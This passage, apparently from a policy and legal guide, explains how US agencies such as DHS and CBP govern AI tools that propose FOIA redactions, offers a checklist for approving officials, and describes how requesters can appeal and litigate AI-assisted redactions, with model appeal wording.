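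DHS's internal rules also provide less protection than before. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that under a directive in effect since September 2026, the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that rules that can be waived this way are not really rules.

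A waiver has to be consistent with government-wide policy, so it can't simply cancel OMB's minimum practices. But those practices don't apply to a tool labeled not high-impact, so oversight of such a tool depends more on DHS's own rules. According to Bowman, the chief AI officer can waive DHS's rules without an independent privacy review, public notice or an expiration date.

CBP adds a further layer of review through its directive *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025), which sets out how the agency must review, approve, track and monitor AI from planning to retirement. An overseer who wants to know how CBP assessed the Google tools should ask for the records of that review.

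### Marshall's risk framework

In a September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall proposes a different way to decide which uses need the most care. Marshall borrows the European Union AI Act's definition of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An agency would assess risk separately for each part of FOIA work, then test whether the tool gets more information to the public faster.

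Marshall puts acknowledgment letters, answers to simple questions about a request's progress, and document management at the low-risk end. Decisions "at the core of FOIA" are at the other end, and deciding whether to withhold a passage must be one of them. The table applies Marshall's formula to tasks along that range. The ratings for the last three tasks are estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections, not Marshall's own.

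| Task | Chance of a mistake | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a request or report its progress | Low | Slight, since staff can send a correction |
| Remove exact duplicates | Low | Slight |
| Redact standard identification numbers | Low | Severe, since the agency can't take back a number |
| Tag records as irrelevant | Varies with the request | Severe, and the requester may never notice |
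| Mark internal advice | High | Moderate to severe, depending on what the public loses |

Considering the likelihood and severity of errors separately helps an office choose its safeguards. With identification numbers, it should concentrate on finding the rare one the tool misses. It should expect many wrong redactions of internal advice and require reviewers to justify any they keep.

Marshall's approach also avoids a weakness in OMB's M-25-21, under which adding a human reviewer can take a tool out of the high-impact category. In Marshall's formula, a reviewer lowers the risk only to the extent that they catch errors. But the formula requires an estimate of the likelihood of harm, and few agencies have published the test results needed to make one.

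Marshall says OMB made a mistake by leaving FOIA off its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Adding it would help modestly. DHS could still decide that its redaction tool isn't high-impact, but it would have to give the chief AI officer a written explanation and publish a summary. CBP's unexplained downgrade of the traveler tool shows that agencies don't always publish their reasons, so OMB would also have to enforce the requirement.

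### The missing Justice Department guidance

In 2024 a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, called on the Justice Department to issue guidance about AI in FOIA work. The department had not done so by September 30, 2026, according to Marshall's essay, and there was no sign of any by early December.

Agencies must apply both OMB's AI rules, which don't cover FOIA exemptions, and FOIA itself, which doesn't mention AI. Neither makes clear whether the letter to a requester must disclose that software proposed the redactions, whether an officer may use a harm statement that a language model wrote, or whether an office can release unmarked pages that nobody has read. Until the Justice Department answers these questions, two agencies with the same software can reach opposite conclusions.

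The closest recent guidance is from the National Archives and covers records of AI use. Graham (2026) reported on it in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Offices can use it to decide which logs to keep, but the National Archives states that the guidance sets no policy on AI governance or privacy.

### A checklist for the approving official

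An official can use this checklist whatever label the tool has. It combines OMB's requirements and recommendations with the evidence on testing and review in earlier sections. Agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase the risk assessments are due, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The safest course is to settle the contract terms before signing and complete the rest of the checklist before the tool handles a real request.

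1. The label: write down whether the use is high-impact and which facts about the review support that answer. OPM offers model wording that commits the agency to revisit its decision if tests or audits show that the review isn't working. A FOIA office could adopt that commitment and track how long reviewers spend on each box.

2. The privacy assessment: the E-Government Act requires one when a federal system handles personal information, and almost any FOIA tool will. Check that it describes the functions staff will actually switch on, including any that tag whole records. If the vendor adds a function later, update the assessment before anyone uses it.

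3. The vendor's use of data: the contract should bar the vendor from using agency records to train or improve its commercial products without express permission, as OMB recommends. OMB also advises agencies to keep the rights to improvements in their data, such as labeling. Each time a reviewer accepts or rejects a box, they label a passage, so the agency should own those decisions and be able to take them to another supplier. The official should also ask whether the AI contract clause that the General Services Administration issued in the fall of 2026 applies. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that people who had commented on the clause were relieved to see it but worried about how it would work in practice.

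4. Test results: require recall and precision for each exemption, measured on the agency's own records. For language models, vendors must supply documentation that includes scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Those scores are no substitute, because a model can do well on general questions and still mark the wrong passages. If the agency can't inspect the model, OMB lets it either send test data to the vendor or query the service itself. The second is better, since it keeps the answer key out of the vendor's hands.

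5. Logs: record the software version, its instructions, every proposed redaction, the reviewer's decision and the reason. If the tool also searches, record the search terms and every system it searched, as the protocol in Sunshine Week's paper requires. Then set a retention period. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI material may become a federal record if an agency relies on it in making decisions, but some such records are "intermediary," and the agency may destroy them once it has created the next version. An office might put proposed redactions in that group and delete them as soon as it released the file. It should keep them until the time for an appeal and a lawsuit has passed.

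6. Conditions for stopping: OMB requires an agency to stop a high-impact tool that breaks the rules, but an official who approves any other tool has to write the conditions. Reasonable ones would be an exposed informant's name, recall below an agreed minimum, reviewers who miss too many planted errors, or a new model that the vendor installed without notice. Name one person who can switch the tool off without asking the vendor, and keep enough trained staff to continue by hand. If the contract has option years, as DHS's planned agreement with Deloitte does, make each renewal depend on new test results. Decide in advance who will recheck the files already released, because switching off the tool won't remove a name that is already online.

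## How a requester can challenge an AI-assisted redaction

A requester can dispute a redaction within the agency, through the federal FOIA ombudsman's office and finally in court. The steps are the same whether or not software proposed the redaction, and the main question is still whether the agency may withhold the text. A court will uphold the redaction if the text is exempt, even if the requester proves that the agency used AI. Evidence about the software is useful mainly for showing that nobody checked its proposals properly.

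### What to look for in the release

A requester should start with the marks for exemptions that depend on facts outside the page, such as "(b)(5)" for internal advice and "(b)(7)(E)" for law enforcement techniques. Software is most likely to be wrong about these. Some signs of over-redaction are visible without the original:

| Sign | Evidence to attach to an appeal | Possible good reason for the redaction |
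|---|---|---|
| The agency hid text on one page and released it on another | Both pages | The release was the mistake, or the same words played a different role in each document |
| It hid a fact that is already public | The web page or court filing | The public version is similar but not the same |
| It removed a whole paragraph to protect one name | A similar paragraph in which it removed only the name | The other details would identify the person |
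| It hid every name, including those of senior officials | The agency's published staff list | The record concerns an official's private life |

People make all these mistakes too, so none of the signs proves that the agency used AI.

If an agency accidentally releases a victim's name, the requester should tell the agency privately instead of attaching the page to a public filing. Agencies may also try to get accidentally released material back. In a January 2026 review of court rulings, the American Society of Access Professionals (2026) listed one such dispute, between Gun Owners of America and the federal firearms bureau, which was then on appeal.

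Public facts can be strong evidence against a redaction. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about one man's sentencing records, the department withheld an entire presentence report even though prosecutors had repeatedly cited it in a public court filing. The judge ruled that the department could not withhold the whole report. It had to check which parts were already public and then justify withholding each part separately.

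Information doesn't become public just because a requester already has it. In July 2025 a judge let the Army withhold legal material that the requester already had from her discrimination case, according to the American Society of Access Professionals.

### The appeal and mediation

FOIA gives a requester at least 90 days from the date of a denial to appeal to the head of the agency. A release with redactions counts as a partial denial. The agency must explain the right to appeal in its letter, where the requester can find the exact deadline and address. The Media Law Resource Center (2023) recommends FOIA Wiki for case summaries and advice on appeals.

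The agency then has 20 working days to decide the appeal. If it misses that deadline, the requester can sue. America First Legal appealed on February 14, 2022, and sued on May 20, three days before the department rejected its appeal.

The appeal should cover everything the requester might later want to challenge in court. Ryan Shapiro, who studied FBI files on political activists, appealed only against what the FBI had withheld. The judge therefore refused to consider whether the FBI had searched properly, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016). The judge accepted, however, that a requester may sometimes learn only in court that a response was inadequate.

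An AI tool may have tagged relevant records as irrelevant before anyone redacted them. A requester should therefore add a sentence challenging the search and any decision to set records aside, even if they don't suspect a mistake.

Many requesters now ask a chatbot to write their appeals, according to MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI’s impact on FOIA and how you can help*, and some of these appeals cite cases that don't exist. Requesters should look up every case before citing it. An appeal that quotes two inconsistently redacted pages from the release needs few legal citations.

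The ombudsman's office, OGIS, offers free mediation. A requester doesn't have to use it before suing, and OGIS can't order an agency to release anything. Mediation doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal, so the requester should file the appeal first. OGIS may be especially helpful for learning how the agency used its software, because FOIA requires agencies to provide records but not to answer questions.

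### What happens in court

Few requesters sue. Foster counts 889 FOIA lawsuits in 2024, about one for every 1,700 requests, and argues that many agencies comply fully only when sued. America First Legal's case fits this pattern. The department refused its request without searching for the records, and only searched and released some after the lawsuit began.

Suing too early can cause delay. In October 2026, a judge denied Public Citizen's request for a partial ruling in a lawsuit that the Department of Justice describes as premature, though the judge let the group add to its complaint. Properly timed lawsuits can also be slow. The day after the Public Citizen ruling, another judge paused a 2024 case against the FDA for six more months. In an earlier case, as Baron and Wilczek recount, the FDA told a court that it needed 55 years to process a request.

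FOIA's rules formally favor the requester. In a FOIA case, the judge decides afresh whether the agency can withhold the information, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. In other cases, courts usually uphold an agency's decision if the evidence reasonably supports it. The agency can't meet its burden in a FOIA case by showing that its software is usually right, because even if a tool's precision is 95%, one in every 20 of its proposed redactions is wrong, and the disputed one may be among them.

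The requester has to argue about text that the agency can read but the requester can't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on judicial review, Mulvey writes that the government "holds all the cards." A judge can read the disputed records privately but doesn't have to. Mulvey has proposed a special FOIA court, partly because there are now more lawsuits than the courts can handle promptly.

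### The Vaughn index and the sworn declaration

Agencies usually defend their redactions with a Vaughn index and a sworn declaration. The index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, lists each withheld passage or document with the exemption claimed and the reason for withholding it. In the declaration, an official explains how the agency searched for the records, reviewed them and decided what to withhold.

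For the deliberative process privilege, the agency has to identify the decision under discussion, the document's role in it, and the positions and authority of the people involved. A good entry for the recommendation in the invented CBP email might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | One-page email, March 12, 2026 |
| Author and recipient | CBP officer at the airport, to the supervisor who decides which inspection rules the airport uses |
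| Withheld text | Nine words at the end of one sentence, recommending a change to an inspection rule |
| Exemption | Exemption 5, deliberative process privilege |
| Decision under discussion | Whether to keep using the rule. The supervisor had not decided when the officer sent the email, and no later decision adopts its wording. |
| Expected harm | CBP needs inspectors to report rules that work badly. Inspectors at this airport would be less willing to criticize a rule still in use if CBP published their criticism. |
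| Separation | CBP released the beginning of the sentence. The email's other redactions have their own entries. |

The requester can't see the nine redacted words but can check much of the rest. For example, if CBP announced a new rule on March 10, the supervisor may already have decided.

An entry that read only "(b)(5): release would discourage frank discussion" would give the requester nothing to check. But an agency with a weak entry can still win the case, because it can add details in its declaration. In the sentencing case, the department's index described the harm in general terms, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the fuller account in an official's declarations and upheld the withholding of an internal memo.

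The judge also held that agencies may need to give less detail about the harm from releasing attorney-client and work-product material, because the risk is more obvious. A requester will therefore find it harder to dispute harm when a tool like Interior's, which looks for attorney-client exchanges, makes a mistake. A better challenge is to question whether the message contains confidential legal advice.

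### Can an official swear to a full review?

Agencies often declare that staff reviewed the records line by line and released everything they could separate. An official can't truthfully swear to that if staff read only the passages the software marked.

No published ruling seems to decide whether such a partial review is enough. Existing law suggests that it could be, as long as the official describes it accurately. The agency's duty to separate releasable text from exempt text applies to what it withheld, all of which is inside the boxes. If a reviewer checked each box, made it as small as possible and read enough of the page to understand the text inside, the official can swear that the agency released everything it reasonably could. The main risk of not reading the unmarked text is to people whose names the software missed.

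This argument fails if reviewers approved the redactions without studying them. It also doesn't cover records that the software withheld in full or set aside as irrelevant, since the requester received no part of them.

A requester needs some evidence to overcome the presumption that an agency has released all the text it could separate from exempt material. Inconsistently redacted pages from the release are useful initial evidence. A log showing that reviewers spent a second or two on each recommended redaction would be stronger evidence.

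A general accusation is much weaker than one backed by evidence. America First Legal argued that political bias had influenced the sentencing recommendation, but the judge wanted evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe it might have. A requester who writes only that "AI is unreliable" would probably do no better.

### Does the agency have to disclose that it used AI?

Probably not in its letter to the requester. FOIA's rules on what the letter must contain don't mention the tools that staff used.

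The 2024 subcommittee report called for the Justice Department guidance, which has still not been issued. Baron lists three ways the report suggested to disclose the use of AI: annual reports to the department, general notices on agency websites, and a statement in each response. Requesters would learn whether the agency had used AI on their own records only from a statement in the response. Including one would take very little effort, since the agency could add a standard sentence to its letters.

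Once an official describes the review under oath, the official should say what the software did and what people checked. Swearing that "FOIA staff identified the exempt material" would mislead the court if software had identified it and staff had only accepted the results.

Courts have begun to examine the government's use of AI outside FOIA cases. In May 2026 a judge blocked about $100 million in cuts to humanities grants and criticized officials' use of ChatGPT to choose which grants to cut, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). The ruling offers limited help to a FOIA requester because the judge found the cuts unconstitutional and beyond the officials' authority. In a FOIA case, the judge decides whether the text is exempt, so a careless process doesn't by itself make a redaction unlawful.

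A FOIA lawsuit by the legal group Democracy Forward seeks records from the State Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development about their use of AI in carrying out major policies. A ruling could help establish which AI records the public can get, but it wouldn't decide how agencies may use AI to redact.

### Getting the instructions, logs and rejected proposals

A requester can file a new FOIA request for an agency's records of how it processed the first one. The best precedent is Shapiro's lawsuit over the FBI's "search slips" and processing notes, which record how its staff handle requests. In 2016 Judge Randolph Moss rejected the FBI's policy of withholding all search slips from investigations, partly because staff had created the slips to answer FOIA requests and not for law enforcement. The FBI also had to justify its claim that the processing notes were deliberative,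 and Moss doubted that an agency could withhold such notes in full, since it must separate facts from opinions.

The next year, the FBI did show that releasing certain slips could help someone evade the law, according to the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017). Lawfare explains that a skilled requester could combine many slips to infer what the FBI was hiding, and that the FBI may withhold them only case by case. In a later ruling, described in the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), another judge applied Exemption 5 to portions of processing notes.

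None of these rulings involved AI, but they suggest how courts might treat the records of a redaction tool:

| Record | Agency's best argument for withholding it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by the agency | They describe secret techniques (Exemption 7(E)) | The agency has to release most of them |
| Instructions or settings written by the vendor | They are confidential business information (Exemption 4) | Depends on how the vendor treats them and what harm release would do |
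| Log of proposals and reviewers' decisions | It contains exempt text from the original records | The agency can hide that text but has to release most counts, times and exemption codes |
| Rejected proposals | They came before the final decision (Exemption 5) | The agency has to release most of them |
| Reviewers' comments on difficult passages | They are internal advice (Exemption 5) | The agency can often withhold them |
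| The vendor's model or source code | It is a trade secret (Exemption 4) | The agency can usually withhold it |

Exemption 5 is a weak basis for withholding redactions that the software proposed and a reviewer rejected. The deliberative process privilege exists so that officials will speak candidly, and publishing the software's proposals won't change what it recommends. If the reviewer rejected a proposed redaction, the agency has usually released the text as well, so the log reveals only that the software was wrong. An agency could answer that the proposals show what its reviewers were considering, but that argument better supports withholding the reviewers' own comments.

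An agency would also have trouble using Exemption 5 to withhold its standing instructions to a redaction tool. Those instructions work like rules that its staff actually apply, and the agency can't treat such rules as mere discussion.

Exemption 4 covers confidential business information only if the agency obtained it from an outside "person", according to the text in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. An agency can't use the exemption for instructions its own staff wrote or results it measured itself. It has a much stronger case for withholding information about a vendor's own product, such as Anata's redaction engine, especially since the *Argus Leader* ruling.

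MuckRock worries that technology companies will claim even basic details of their services as trade secrets. This is a serious risk, but courts don't accept every such claim. In Johnstone's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), a federal appeals court ordered the Labor Department to release contractors' reports on the makeup of their workforces. The essay *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* points to two appeals court decisions that could limit the effect of *Argus Leader*.

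HHS keeps its logs for 18 months, so a requester who asks for them only after a long wait, an appeal and a lawsuit may find that they no longer exist. Asking before suing also avoids a dispute over whether notes made after a lawsuit began are legal work product. The FBI claimed in the Shapiro case that such notes were, and the judge called the question a new one.

### Proposals for more transparency

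Protocols presented in March 2026 for Sunshine Week, an annual open-government event, would require the software to produce a Vaughn index identifying the exemption for every redaction. The software would also have to work on a copy of the record and keep an audit trail that lets people find and correct its mistakes.

The index would be the biggest change for requesters, who now rarely receive one without suing. It would have to include the facts and the expected harm, because a list of exemptions would add little to the marks already on the page. The unredacted original matters most on appeal, because the appeals officer needs to see the text under each box.

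Ronald Capaldi proposes broader changes in an article listed in the Journal of the National Association of Administrative Law Judiciary's *Volume 45, Issue 2* (2025). According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), he calls for audits of the algorithms and wants agencies to explain publicly how they use AI on requests. He would also clarify the trade secret exemption so that agencies can't use it to hide procedures that contractors develop for them. Howard goes further and argues that government code should be subject to FOIA.

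An audit can show that a tool wrongly marks a third of all internal advice, but not whether a particular sentence is exempt. The audit would still help a requester persuade an appeals officer to look again. Capaldi's proposed change to the exemption would probably require Congress to act, but an agency could achieve some of the same effect by requiring vendor contracts to let it publish instructions and test results.

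AI might also improve the reasons that requesters receive. The HHS pilot tool attaches a reason to each proposed redaction and, according to HHS, also refers to agency guidance and the requirements of the case. If HHS sent them those reasons, requesters would learn much more than they do from a "(b)(5)" mark and could often decide whether to appeal.

A persuasive explanation from a language model can make a careless decision look careful. Lawyers also write justifications after the fact. In the sentencing case, the department named the wrong privilege in its first brief, but the judge let it rely on the right one because the department had already named it in its declaration.

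A reason written after a redaction decision can be a valid legal argument, but it isn't evidence of how the agency made the decision. Only records made at the time can show that, such as a log of when the reviewer opened the page, what they looked up and what they changed. Requesters should welcome AI-written reasons that contain facts they can check, but they should also ask for the log.

### Model wording for an appeal

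This example continues the invented case of the reporter who asked CBP for emails. A requester writing to another agency would change the supplier's name.

> I appeal the partial denial of my request for emails about passenger inspections. I challenge all the redactions, the adequacy of the search, and any decision to set records aside as non-responsive or duplicate. On page 4, CBP cited Exemption 5 to withhold the end of a sentence that begins "I recommend". Please tell me which privilege CBP claims, whether it had made a decision when the officer wrote the sentence, whether it later adopted the recommendation, and what specific harm it expects from release. If CBP cannot answer these questions, please release the text. On page 9, CBP withheld a sentence that it released on page 2. I attach both pages. Press reports say that CBP planned to use Google software to propose redactions. Please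 tell me whether software proposed any of these redactions or set aside any records, and which product and version CBP used. Please also tell me whether an employee read every page in full or only the marked passages, who checked the facts behind each Exemption 5 and 7(E) redaction, who wrote the reasons, and how many proposed redactions reviewers accepted, changed and rejected. Please have someone who did not take part in the first review read the original pages before seeing the redactions. Please keep the original records, the software's instructions and its logs until this appeal and any lawsuit are over.

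CBP doesn't have to answer the four numbered questions, so the reporter should send a separate FOIA request on the same day:

> I request the instructions, settings and logs of any software that CBP used to process my earlier request, including proposed redactions that reviewers rejected. If a log contains exempt text from the emails, please redact that text and release the rest, including the times, the exemption codes and the reviewers' decisions.
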